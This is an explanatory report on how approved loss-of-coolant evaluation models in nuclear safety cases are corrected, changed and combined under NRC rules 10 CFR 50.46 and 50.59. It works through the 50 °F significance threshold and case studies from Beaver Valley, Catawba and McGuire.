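# Revising and combining approved analysis models in safety cases for high-consequence systems

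## What an approved analysis model is, and what the approval covers

Engineers who build a nuclear reactor, an aircraft or a medical device have to predict how it will behave when something fails. They can seldom test this directly, so they calculate it. For example, they calculate how hot a reactor's fuel would get if the main coolant pipe broke. A regulator examines the calculation and, if satisfied, approves it. The approved calculation may then be used for many years and at many sites. During that time, someone may find a mistake in it, new experiments may yield a better formula for one of its steps, or a plant's owner may want to use it for an accident it wasn't originally meant to cover. Each time, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds and, if not, who must re-examine the calculation and how much of it.

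The calculation is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. They trace the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. They propose safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In the United States, a nuclear plant's safety analysis report serves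 much the same purpose. It describes the plant and the analyses on which the licence rests, and the owner keeps it up to date.

An analysis model is the calculation or test procedure that produces a safety result, together with its assumptions, inputs and rules of use. It supplies part of the evidence in a safety case, and its scope may differ from that of the case.

### A broken pipe

In a light-water reactor, ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel, which consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fission products keep giving off heat as they decay. The cladding gets hotter, and above a certain temperature its zirconium alloy reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat. An emergency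 core cooling system pumps water back in, and the analysis has to show that this water arrives soon enough.

*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, section 10 CFR 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "soon enough" numerically. The peak cladding temperature, which is the highest cladding temperature calculated in the analysis, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen generated may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the radioactivity requires. Numerical values of this kind are called acceptance limits, and the distance from a calculated value to its limit is the margin. For example, a hypothetical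 calculated peak of 1,950 °F would leave a margin of 250 °F.

Margin depends on the model as well as on the plant. If engineers replace one formula in the calculation and the calculated peak rises to 2,050 °F, the margin shrinks by 100 °F even though the plant is unchanged. The calculation may also be conservative, meaning that engineers chose assumptions that make it overstate the temperature. The real peak would then be lower than the calculated one, but the margin does not include this difference. A change to the model can remove this conservatism while the margin stays the same or even grows, which is one reason why a large margin does not by itself settle whether a changed model is acceptable.

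### More than a computer program

For loss-of-coolant accidents, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves what it calls an evaluation model. Paragraph (c)(2) of the same rule defines this as the whole calculational framework. It includes the computer programs and everything else needed to apply the framework to a particular accident: the mathematical models, the assumptions inside the programs, the parameter values, the procedure for preparing input and treating output, and a specification of any part of the analysis done outside the programs.

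Under this broad definition, two teams that run identical software are using different evaluation models if they follow different rules for dividing a reactor's pipes and vessels into cells. Analysts make this division to simulate the reactor, and the result depends partly on how they do it. *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the NRC's instructions to its own reviewers, lists this choice among the sources of uncertainty that a developer must address. The reviewers also check that the user manual prescribes the acceptable program options for each kind of accident, and that a missing or out-of-range required input would either stop the program or be caught by an independent checker. An owner who alters one of these rules has changed the approved model, even if the code stays the same.

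Approval of a program also does not cover every analysis run on it. Programs such as RELAP5 and TRAC can simulate many events in many kinds of plant, and the NRC reviews some such programs generically to save work later. It still expects the developer to state the program's intended range and support it with tests. Each plant and event then needs an evaluation model built on the program, with its own account of which physics matters.

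### How a method earns approval

In February 2006 the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, published a notice of two matching documents. Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out practices for developing analysis methods, and the review instructions just mentioned describe what NRC staff should look for in the result. The NRC's regulatory guides are not binding, so a developer may take another approach if it supports the findings required for a licence.

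The developer first describes the plant, its initial state, the event that starts the accident and each phase that follows. Specialists then list the physical processes involved and rank them by their influence on the figures that matter, such as peak cladding temperature. A highly ranked process needs an accurate model and detailed tests, while a rougher model is enough for a minor one. The NRC warns its reviewers that early rankings rely on expert opinion and can be subjective, so the developer should repeat the ranking as results come in from experiments and trial calculations.

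Next the developer builds the model from two kinds of equation. Field equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and they hold very widely. They have more unknowns than equations, so the developer adds closure relationships, which are often approximations fitted to experiments and valid over a much narrower range. Newton's law of cooling is a simple example. It gives the heat leaving a surface as q = h(T<sub>surface</sub> − T<sub>fluid</sub>), where h comes from an experiment or a formula. Using it assumes that heat radiation is insignificant, and if that assumption fails, the result is wrong however exact the field equations are. Much of what can go wrong when somebody reuses or alters an approved model comes from using closure relationships outside their range.

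The developer then tests a frozen version of the model and submits that same version. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as heat transfer from a hot rod to steam, and show how far off the formula for it may be. Integral tests run many processes together in a reactor loop, usually scaled down, and show whether the model gets their interactions right. A scaling analysis has to justify applying the conclusions to a full-size power station. Reviewers also compare every important measured quantity with the prediction, since a model can reach the right answer through errors that cancel. In a case described by the NRC, a code predicted peak cladding temperatures well for the phase in which water refloods the core, but it got the proportion of steam in the core wrong, which strongly affects the temperature.

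Engineers in many fields call this work verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, or VVUQ. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing its results with exact mathematical solutions. Validation uses the experiments to check whether the equations match reality. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the result may still be. In the NRC's scheme, when someone uses the code for a licence, the combined uncertainty of the code and of its application to the plant must be smaller than the design margin for the quantity in question. The developer must also keep the model under a quality assurance programme that controls versions and handles errors, and have it peer reviewed at key steps, with some reviewers who had no part in the development.

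The requirement for a frozen version affects every later change, because evidence for one version of the model does not automatically apply to the next. The NRC asks developers to justify any test result from another version case by case, since even "small" changes can shift results that nobody expected them to affect.

### The topical report and its conditions

A method that several plants will use usually reaches the NRC as a topical report, a generic document that the agency reviews once so that many licensees can refer to it. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022) divides the review into seven phases, from submission to the approved edition. The staff check that the report is complete, then draft a safety evaluation with gaps, which they call "holes", and turn each one into a question for the sponsor. Once the answers fill the holes, the staff issue the final safety evaluation. The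 sponsor then produces the approved edition, which has "-A" after its number and contains the corrected report, the questions and answers, and the evaluation. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, took its loss-of-coolant evaluation model through this process, and the NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* dates the approved edition of Revision 5 to 16 May 2025.

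How long a review takes depends on how much is new. A complex report, whether new or revised, may take up to two years, and a simpler one should take less than a year. The staff plan on six months for a minor revision. If a revision doesn't affect the existing safety evaluation, as when a report is transferred to another vendor, the staff only confirm that the evaluation is unaffected.

The safety evaluation states where the method applies, for example to one type of reactor or fuel, and attaches limitations and conditions that restrict its use. A limitation marks where the method applies, such as a certain range of pressures, even if the underlying formula would work at any pressure. A condition names something that a user must still supply, such as data showing that a particular plant meets the acceptance limits. The staff may also impose limitations and conditions when a sponsor cannot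 fully answer a question, so a restriction sometimes reflects missing evidence rather than a physical boundary. An engineer who later wants to lift a restriction needs to know which kind it is, and can look in the questions and answers bound into the approved edition.

A plant owner who cites an approved report must show that the plant falls within the report's conditions. If it does not, the owner needs a full independent analysis showing that the use of the report satisfies the regulations and is suitably conservative, according to the NRC's *Governing Regulations and Requirements for Topical Reports*. NRC staff sometimes review parts of an unapproved report to decide one plant's request, but this does not approve the report for anyone else.

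### Conservative models and realistic ones

US rules allow two kinds of evaluation model for a loss-of-coolant accident, and a change means something different in each.

The older kind of model follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, which prescribes pessimistic assumptions. The analyst normally assumes that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and sets the heat from the decay of fission products at 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft standard. The analyst uses a 1962 equation for the reaction between cladding and steam, and must assume that a lack of steam never limits the reaction. The analyst also assumes that the most damaging single failure of emergency cooling equipment has already happened. The analyst does not have to estimate the model's uncertainty, because the pessimistic assumptions are supposed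 to cover it.

By the 1980s, a large body of research had shown how pessimistic this approach was. The Commission explained in the Federal Register (1988) that actual cladding temperatures would be far below the calculated ones, and that the overestimate was restricting the operation of some reactors and might even lead to worse design and operating procedures. Its rule of that year therefore allowed a second kind of model, the best-estimate model, which describes the accident as realistically as possible and then accounts for its own uncertainty. The rule requires a high probability that the results stay within the limits, and the Commission considered the 95th percentile adequate. For the cladding, the test is T<sub>95</sub> ≤ 2,200 °F, where T<sub>95</sub> is the temperature below which 95% of the estimated distribution lies. The Commission acknowledged that nobody could derive such a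 probability with full mathematical rigour, and asked developers to state their simplifying assumptions so that it could evaluate them.

One commenter called the change illegal because it rested solely on saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The Commission replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and may shrink as the uncertainty does, though it acknowledged that cost may have played a part. The reply is persuasive about the old models, which experiments had shown to be very pessimistic. The evidence for the new ones was thinner at the time. The NRC's advisory committee and a second group of reviewers both liked the agency's method for estimating uncertainty, but noted that no one had yet demonstrated it for small breaks or for the reflooding phase of large ones. The Commission kept Appendix K models acceptable indefinitely, reasoning that large breaks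 are so improbable that the choice of method hardly affects the risk to the public. A margin of 200 °F can thus come from either kind of model, but the two figures are not comparable, because an Appendix K model includes an unknown amount of conservatism and a new model includes an explicit allowance for error.

The same rule makes an exception for one approved formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation. Research had found that it overstates the heat that steam carries away under certain conditions, which makes the calculated fuel temperature too low. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but let existing models keep it, because comparisons with the agency's own realistic codes showed that those models were very conservative overall. The permission lapses for those conditions once later changes and corrections have together lowered a model's calculated peak temperature by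 50 °F or more. The approval here covered the model as a whole, including a part known to be wrong, and an improvement elsewhere in the model can end the permission to use that part.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest case is an error, such as a mistyped constant or a misread input rule, which means the model was never quite what its reviewers believed it to be. Nobody intended the change, and plants may already be operating on the basis of the faulty result. The owner of a US reactor must estimate the error's effect on the calculated temperature and report it, within 30 days if the shift exceeds 50 °F.

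Engineers change an element when they deliberately replace one correlation, assumption or numerical scheme and leave the rest of the model alone. NRC reviewers may review only the new material if they find that nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval, including the range over which the method applies. Otherwise they must review the entire model. A new version of a simple heat-transfer formula may need only two small sets of tests, one for the process it describes and one to check that nothing else has changed. Replacing a model that treats water and steam as a coupled mixture with one that uses separate equations for each calls for an extensive review. A plant's owner also faces the separate legal question of whether the change is a departure, meaning a change of method that needs the NRC's approval beforehand.

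Sometimes an owner replaces one method with another that is already approved, perhaps at a different plant or for a different accident. Even if every part of the new method is sound, it may not suit the owner's use. The conditions of the approval and a comparison of the two plants show whether it does.

When two approved methods are joined, the second may need a quantity that the first never had to predict accurately. For example, one program may calculate the flow of water through a reactor, and another may use the result to calculate how hot a single fuel rod becomes. The NRC asks for documented procedures to make sure that the transfer is complete and correct. Joining methods can also make responsibility unclear. During the 1988 rulemaking, a commenter suggested that companies supplying replacement fuel need not repeat the whole accident analysis, arguing that new fuel leaves the hydraulics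 unchanged. According to the Federal Register, the Commission accepted the technical point but refused the suggestion because it would be unclear who was responsible if an error turned up later.

All of these are changes to the analysis. Replacing a pump or raising a reactor's power is a change to the plant, which raises different questions, starting with whether the altered plant is safe. The analyst runs the old model with new inputs to calculate a new margin. The two kinds of change often occur together, because new hardware can take a plant outside the range for which its model is approved. A new cladding alloy, for example, may swell, burst and oxidise differently, and the formulas for all three are in the evaluation model. Three commenters on the 1987 draft rule asked the Commission to open it to other zirconium alloys. In the 1988 final rule, the Commission declined to do so without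 a separate rulemaking, and the current text names only zircaloy and ZIRLO.

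## Correcting errors in an approved model

Errors in an approved model are usually found while reactors are operating based on its results. An engineer finds a wrong sign or a misapplied formula in a program, and the calculated temperature is slightly off for every plant that relied on it. For loss-of-coolant accidents, paragraph (a)(3) of 10 CFR 50.46 requires the owner to estimate how many degrees the error changes the calculated temperature. The size of the estimate determines how soon the owner must report the error to the NRC and what the owner must do next. This avoids shutting down every affected plant until the analysis is repeated, which would be out of proportion to most errors, and keeps errors from accumulating until the next planned analysis.

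### From estimate to reanalysis

The duty in the Code of Federal Regulations covers any change to or error in an evaluation model or its application. Entering the wrong pressure for a particular plant therefore counts, even if the program itself is sound. The owner estimates how much each change or error alters the peak cladding temperature from the result given by the last acceptable model. The estimate is for the limiting transient, which is the accident with the highest calculated temperature.

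Write ΔT<sub>i</sub> for the estimated effect of item i. An item is significant if its own effect is more than 50 °F in either direction, so a correction that lowers the temperature by 60 °F is significant as well. Items are also significant together if their magnitudes add up to more than 50 °F:

|ΔT<sub>1</sub>| + |ΔT<sub>2</sub>| + … + |ΔT<sub>n</sub>| > 50 °F

At least once a year, the owner must report every change or error that affects the temperature calculation, giving its nature and estimated effect. If the change or error is significant, the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a reanalysis or other action to show compliance. Unless the plant already has an NRC-approved scheduling system, NRC staff set the schedule within 60 days of receiving the proposal.

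A correction of any size that pushes a result past an acceptance limit is a reportable event under separate NRC rules, and the owner must propose immediate steps to show compliance or to bring the plant back into it. The NRC's director of reactor regulation may also restrict a reactor's operation if the submitted evaluations don't meet the rule. If the model belongs to a standard reactor design, the holder of the design approval must inform the owners who rely on it as well as the NRC.

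Suppose a plant's calculated peak temperature is 1,950 °F. Correcting one error adds 30 °F and correcting another subtracts 25 °F, so the corrected peak is 1,955 °F, which is 5 °F higher and far below the limit of 2,200 °F. But the magnitudes of the two corrections add up to 55 °F, so together they are significant and the owner must report them within 30 days. If the second correction had subtracted 15 °F instead, the sum would have been 45 °F and the annual report would have been enough, even though the net change would have been larger, at +15 °F.

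### Why errors may not cancel

That result makes sense if the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model is still the one the NRC approved, though it would look perverse if the purpose were to find out whether the plant is hotter than its owner thought. The NRC based its approval on tests run with both mistakes in the program. If the predictions matched the experiments, that may have been partly because one mistake hid the other. Two corrections of 30 and 25 °F are evidence that the model was less reliable than the reviewers believed, even though the net change is small.

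The estimates are also uncertain, and the uncertainty depends on the size of each correction. If each estimate in the example could be off by 30% of its own value, the first correction is between 21 and 39 °F, the second is between −17.5 and −32.5 °F, and the net effect is between −11.5 and +21.5 °F. The possible error of 16.5 °F either way is 30% of 55 °F, the sum of the magnitudes, and can't be determined from the net figure of 5 °F alone.

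Letting improvements cancel errors would also give owners an incentive to time their improvements. An owner could hold back an improvement that lowers the calculated temperature until an error turned up, then adopt it to keep the net figure under 50 °F. If the owner did this repeatedly, the model would drift further and further from the approved version without ever triggering the 30-day report.

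The drawback is that the sum can only grow until it is reset, so a model under active maintenance will eventually pass 50 °F through small, mostly harmless fixes. The rule also does not specify when the sum resets. This drawback seems acceptable when the consequence is a letter to the regulator, but less so when it is a full reanalysis, which may be why the owner gets to propose the schedule.

### LOCBART and NOTRUMP at Beaver Valley

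Myers (2000), a senior vice president of FirstEnergy, reported three new errors to the NRC in *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models*. The errors were in two Westinghouse programs and affected the two reactors FirstEnergy operated at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Two were in LOCBART, which calculates how hot the cladding gets after a large pipe break, and the third was in NOTRUMP, which simulates small breaks.

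One LOCBART error was a wrongly programmed multiplier in the formula for heat passing from the cladding through a film of steam, which made the heat transfer slightly too weak. Correcting it lowered the calculated cladding temperature for some plants, as expected, but Westinghouse's calculations for representative plants showed a small increase for others. The adjustment to Beaver Valley's large-break result was +9 °F. The second error was a value for emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface radiates heat, that was much lower than the approved report specified. The adjustment for this error was −12 °F.

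NOTRUMP divides the water in the reactor into a stack of cells. The calculated water level sometimes got stuck at the boundary between two cells, and the flow then stopped agreeing with the program's own momentum equation. The correction was +13 °F. Westinghouse noted that part of the problem came from modelling choices documented when the program was first licensed, not from faulty code. Whether that part is an error or a change is debatable, but the question did not have to be settled because the rule treats the two alike.

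The two LOCBART corrections total −3 °F net and 21 °F in magnitude, both well below 50 °F. Myers reported them within 30 days because the earlier changes and errors had already used up the allowance, which made any further correction significant, however small.

Myers's attached list shows that the accumulated adjustments for a large break at unit 1 add up to +74 °F net, but their magnitudes total 382 °F. One of the largest, +73 °F, corrected a core pressure copied wrongly into the input. Another, +72 °F, corrected a logic error that made the program calculate the reaction between cladding and steam three times in every time step. An improvement that let the model account for steam escaping through a gap around the reactor's outlet nozzles contributed −111 °F.

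Westinghouse described this last change as effective in offsetting another item on the list, the effect of having more power near the top of the core, because both act late in the accident. The offset may well be physically sound, since steam can pass through a real gap. But it depends on timing, and the two effects might not coincide in an accident that unfolds differently. A rule that counted only the net change would have recorded zero for two changes on the small-break list that total 300 °F in magnitude: +150 °F for the treatment of emergency water injected into the broken loop, and −150 °F for an improved model of condensation.

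With all adjustments applied, the calculated peak for a large break was 2,161 °F at unit 1 and 2,147 °F at unit 2, which left margins of 39 and 53 °F. FirstEnergy planned to finish the reanalysis in June 2002, almost two years later, because its planned power increase at both units would require new calculations anyway. This saved work, but it meant that unit 1 would rely on a sum of separate estimates until then. If every estimate were 10% off in the unfavourable direction, the peak would be 38 °F higher and the margin would be almost gone. If the estimates were each off by 10% independently, which is more plausible, the typical error would be about 16 °F.

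### Fuel that conducts heat less well as it burns

The Beaver Valley errors were mostly mistakes in programming or input. A more difficult case arose when approved codes left out a physical effect, the decline in uranium oxide's ability to conduct heat as it is used. Fission causes this decline by damaging the oxide's crystal structure and leaving other elements in it. At the same power, used pellets therefore run hotter inside and hold more heat when a pipe breaks, and this heat then has to pass through the cladding.

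The NRC alerted the industry to the problem in 2009. In December 2011 Westinghouse notified the agency that, in an analysis for one plant, the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100 °F. The NRC issued Information Notice 2011-21 on 13 December, warning that the error could put the temperatures calculated for a number of plants above 2,200 °F. In 2012 it demanded information from the owners of 11 plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*. NRC reactor office director Eric Leeds said publicly that Westinghouse needed to do more to account for the effect in its fuel codes.

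Duke Energy received one of these demands for its Catawba and McGuire stations, which have two reactors each. Its answer of 16 March 2012 also served as its 30-day report. *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46* (Annacone, 2013), which covers all the company's model changes and errors during 2012, gives the figures used here. The calculated temperature has two peaks while water refloods the core. The estimated effect was +114 °F on the first peak and +15 °F on the second. Only the +15 °F went into the running total, because the second peak was higher in the existing analysis, at 2,028 °F.

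Before estimating this effect, Duke replaced the fuel data in the existing analysis, which came from version 3.4 of PAD, a Westinghouse fuel design code, with data from version 4.0. This lowered both peaks by an estimated 75 °F. Annacone explains that Duke made the switch first so that the estimate for conductivity would not include unrelated differences between the two versions. That is a reasonable way to isolate an effect, but it also turned an increase into a decrease. The two changes total −60 °F at Catawba. At McGuire, a small rise in reactor power added 16 °F, which brings the total to −44 °F.

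| Large-break case | Net change | Sum of magnitudes | Peak afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical pair of errors | +5 °F | 55 °F | 1,955 °F |
| Beaver Valley 1, all listed adjustments | +74 °F | 382 °F | 2,161 °F |
| McGuire, items for 2012 | −44 °F | 106 °F | 2,101 °F |
| Catawba, items for 2012 | −60 °F | 90 °F | 2,085 °F |

Under a rule that counted only the net change, McGuire's −44 °F would have passed as minor, even though Duke had to correct for missing physics that year. The sum of magnitudes counted both that correction and the input change. NRC staff reviewed Duke's estimate and accepted it in November 2012.

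The peaks at both stations also include 117 °F from five earlier upward corrections that Duke had reported between 2001 and 2005. Annacone's totals of 90 °F for Catawba and 106 °F for McGuire cover only the items in that year's report, so they exclude these corrections. With them included, the magnitudes of all corrections since the original analysis add up to 207 °F at Catawba and 223 °F at McGuire.

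The episode shows that the reporting rule's duty to estimate and report depends on somebody accepting that there is an error. More than two years passed between the NRC's first alert and the notice of a 100 °F effect, and the owners provided plant-specific estimates only after the agency demanded them. A 30-day deadline does little while everyone agrees that an effect exists but nobody has yet worked out how large it is.

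### Estimating an error with the model that contained it

A sceptic could object that the procedure is circular, because an owner who learns that the model is wrong then uses that model to calculate how much the error matters.

The owner needs to estimate only how much a correction changes the calculated temperature, so engineers run the same accident with and without the correction and subtract one temperature from the other. Faults that affect both runs equally cancel out. This works well for an error in a single line of code. For example, Westinghouse found a wrong sign in the LOCBART routine that distributes power within a fuel pellet, and its test runs showed that correcting it changed the temperature by less than 0.1 °F. The method works much less well for an effect that the program doesn't represent, because someone has to build the missing part before the second run. That is presumably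 one reason the conductivity estimates took so long.

A second weakness appears when owners add the estimates together. If correction A alone changes the peak by ΔT<sub>A</sub> and correction B alone by ΔT<sub>B</sub>, the two together change it by

ΔT<sub>A</sub> + ΔT<sub>B</sub> + I

where I is whatever comes from their interaction. A list of separate adjustments leaves I out. Near the limit it may matter, because the heat-releasing reaction between cladding and steam speeds up with temperature, so a correction worth 10 °F at 1,800 °F can be worth more at 2,150 °F.

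Westinghouse sometimes dealt with interaction by evaluating closely related items together. For example, it assigned a single figure of +10 °F to two corrections to SBLOCTA, the program that calculates fuel-rod temperatures in small breaks. This is physically sounder than adding separate estimates for corrections that affect each other, but it lets errors cancel within the group, which the sum of magnitudes is meant to prevent. The conductivity estimate for Catawba and McGuire also allows cancellation. It combines the fuel's loss of conductivity with the fact that older fuel can no longer reach the highest local power, which tends to lower the temperature.

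One entry in the Beaver Valley letter shows how to guard against grouped changes hiding large, offsetting effects. Westinghouse had revised several parts of its fuel-rod models at once and had also corrected an equation for cladding strain that the large-break program was evaluating twice per time step. It calculated the combined effect and also ran the strain correction on its own to check that no large effects were offsetting each other. The rule doesn't require this check, but it takes little work and addresses most of the concern about grouping.

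Many estimates involve hardly any calculation. Annacone lists several corrections at 0 °F, one of them based on "sample calculations and engineering judgment". For small breaks, Westinghouse judged from the physics and a few sensitivity runs that the loss of conductivity had a negligible effect. At McGuire the calculated small-break peak was 1,323 °F, so this judgement would have to be wrong by almost 900 °F for the peak to reach the limit. Such judgement is harder to accept at Beaver Valley 1, where overlooking 40 °F would have been enough to reach the limit.

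The better defence of these rough estimates is that they are temporary. They determine how urgently the owner must act, and the reanalysis then replaces them with a calculation that applies all the corrections together. In Myers's list, a note marks the items whose effects Westinghouse no longer estimates because a later analysis includes them. But this defence depends on how soon the reanalysis is done. The analysis behind the Catawba and McGuire figures had been accumulating adjustments for more than a decade.

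### A threshold that ignores the margin

The same 50 °F test applies to a plant at 1,323 °F and one at 2,161 °F. This seems odd, since an upward correction of 40 °F would put the second plant over the limit, while the first has room for several hundred degrees.

The separate duty to act at once applies when a correction takes the calculated temperature over the 2,200 °F limit. At Beaver Valley 1, a new correction of +40 °F would have been below the 50 °F threshold by itself, but it would have brought the result to 2,201 °F and so required immediate steps. An error of 60 °F at a plant with a huge margin must be reported within 30 days, even though no limit is in danger. That is defensible if the test measures confidence in the model, because the margin is also a result of the model, and an owner who cited it to show that a large error was harmless would be relying on the calculation that had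 just turned out to be wrong.

A gap remains between the two triggers. If a plant's newly completed analysis gives 2,161 °F, no earlier corrections count against it, and a new error that adds 35 °F brings it to 2,196 °F. This change is not significant and does not break the limit, so the owner may wait for the annual report even though only 4 °F of margin remains. A second threshold, set as a fraction of the remaining margin, would catch this case. It would add a complication, and summing the magnitudes of corrections already narrows the gap in practice because few models stay free of corrections for long. Adding the threshold still seems justified for plants within about 50 °F of the limit, where the present test is least informative.

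Temperature is also the only quantity that counts towards significance, although the rule limits oxidation and hydrogen as well. Correcting the LOCBART error that repeated the reaction between cladding and steam raised the calculated temperature but reduced the calculated oxidation. Correcting a different error might instead bring the calculated oxidation much closer to the 17% limit while barely changing the temperature. The owner would then have no duty to report the error within 30 days unless the result exceeded the limit.

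### Proposed changes to the rule

The NRC has tried to revise the section before. Its *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed a replacement, section 50.46c, whose reporting provisions covered a measure of oxidation as well as peak cladding temperature. Experiments had given the agency a reason to look beyond temperature. According to *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2015), a preliminary draft of the final rule, they had revealed new ways in which cladding becomes brittle, so the existing limits of 2,200 °F and 17% oxidation might not always keep it ductile after the water returns. The draft had its own provisions on reporting and on what counts as a significant change or error.

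Staff sent the draft final rule to the Commission in March 2016, and the NRC still described it as pending in a later reply to a petition. The NRC also denied Ralph O. Meyer's August 2022 petition to amend section 50.46.

The NRC (2026) then proposed a much broader package on 1 July that would rewrite large parts of its licensing rules. The summary of major provisions in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no change to the duty to estimate and report errors under section 50.46. Amendments to section 50.59 and its counterpart for newer reactor types would give owners new freedom to change methods without prior approval. The proposed rules for more highly enriched fuel would also add requirements on fuel that fragments and disperses, which could give owners more to calculate for a loss-of-coolant accident.

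The package was still a proposal in August 2026, when Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) described the agency's public meetings on it. In the Code of Federal Regulations as of 17 July 2026, the 50 °F threshold, the sum of magnitudes and the 30-day deadline remain in force, and the latest amendment listed for section 50.46 is from August 2007.

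## Changing one element of a method

A reactor's owner must correct errors in a model, but many other changes are optional. An engineer may want to replace an old formula with a newer one, drop an assumption that experiments have shown to be too pessimistic, or move a program to a different kind of computer, and leave the rest of the method alone. Under US rules, the owner needs the NRC's prior approval for some of these changes but not others, depending mainly on which way the change moves the calculated result.

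The rule is section 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers changes to the plant and its procedures as well as to the analyses behind them. It does not apply where another regulation has more specific criteria, so the 50 °F test still governs changes that affect peak cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident. Section 50.59 does apply to many of the other calculations in a safety analysis report, such as pressure inside the containment building, stress in pipes during an earthquake and radiation dose after an accident.

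### What an owner may change alone

The owner first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If so, the NRC has to approve the change. If not, the owner tests the change against eight criteria and needs a licence amendment if it meets any of them. Four apply if the change would make accidents or malfunctions already covered in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent or more harmful. Two apply if it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another applies if it would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment. The last, in paragraph (c)(2)(viii), applies if the change is a departure from a method of evaluation described in the safety analysis report.

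The owner does this evaluation, writes it down and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC usually learns of a change after the owner has made it.

*Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains how to apply the criteria. The figures below come from its final draft of February 2000. It describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, not the final judgement on safety, because the owner should already have established that the change is safe. A change that needs approval may therefore be sound.

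Section 50.59 dates from 1962. The wording in force before the NRC's 1999 revision required owners to get approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, however slightly, or that reduced the "margin of safety" defined in the basis for a technical specification. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that owners wrote lengthy applications for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and sometimes withdrew beneficial changes to avoid the process. In 1996 it also became obvious that the industry and the NRC had been interpreting the rule differently. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which published the revised rule, allowed minimal increases without approval and replaced the margin-of-safety criterion with the two criteria on barrier limits and methods.

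### Why methods have their own criterion

The 1999 notice distinguishes two sources of margin that the NRC wanted to protect. The first is in the limit itself, which the designers set well below the point where the barrier would fail. The second is the conservatism of the method used to show that the plant meets the limit. So far, this report has used "margin" for a third quantity, the distance between the calculated result and the limit, which the rule largely lets the owner use up.

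In one of the NRC's examples, a plant's safety analysis report states that its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators after an accident, deliver 700 gallons per minute. Tests show that they now deliver only 500. The owner repeats the safety analyses with the same methods, finds that the plant still meets every limit at 500, and decides to keep the pumps. The barrier criterion does not require approval, because the limits have not changed and the new results still meet them.

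Five commenters argued that the NRC should leave methods out of the rule because the limits are already conservative. The Commission disagreed, largely because the revised rule let results rise to the limit without review. If owners could also choose the calculation method, they would control both sides of the comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute preferred to control methods through guidance, but the Commission doubted that guidance would be rigorous enough to make owners apply the requirement uniformly. The Commission also considered requiring analyses to meet "applicable standards" but rejected the phrase as too vague.

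### Why less margin counts as conservative

Under the rule, changing any element of a method is a departure unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A result is "conservative" if it is closer to the limit than the old one. Switching to a different method that the NRC has approved for the intended application is subject to a separate test.

Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute uses the example of a containment building with a pressure limit of 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The existing analysis of the worst accident gives a peak of 45 psig. If a revised method gives 48, the change is conservative and the owner may make it without NRC approval. If it gives 40, the change is non-conservative and the NRC must approve it first.

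The building and the accident are the same in both cases, so a method that predicts 48 psig is more pessimistic than one that predicts 40 psig, even though 40 sounds safer. The method that predicts 40 gives the owner 5 psi of margin that the earlier analysis did not show, and the owner can then use that margin to make changes to the plant.

Suppose the owner also wants to install equipment that would add 9 psi to the calculated peak. The old method gives 54 psig, which exceeds the limit, so the NRC has to review the equipment. The new method gives 49 psig, so the barrier criterion lets the owner install the equipment without NRC review. If the owner could also adopt the new method without review, the NRC would review neither the equipment nor the calculation that made it acceptable. Requiring approval for the method prevents this. Once the NRC has approved the method, the owner can use the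 extra margin like any other.

A change to a method is conservative if it moves the result closer to the limit, but the word has the opposite meaning for a change to the plant, where the extra margin comes from the hardware. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, explains that a new pump or valve is conservative if the unchanged method then gives a result further from the limit.

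The test depends on which way a change moves the result, regardless of whether the method is correct. A formula that lowers the calculated pressure to 40 psi needs approval even if it has better experimental support, while a cruder formula that raises it to 48 psi does not. This is tolerable because needing approval only means that the NRC must review the change, and a mistake that makes the plant seem worse than it is does not free any margin. But the test gives owners a reason to avoid more pessimistic physics. An owner who adopts the method that gives 48 psi and later drops the new element would lower the result by 3 psi, which is a non-conservative change unless the owner can justify it as a return to an approved method.

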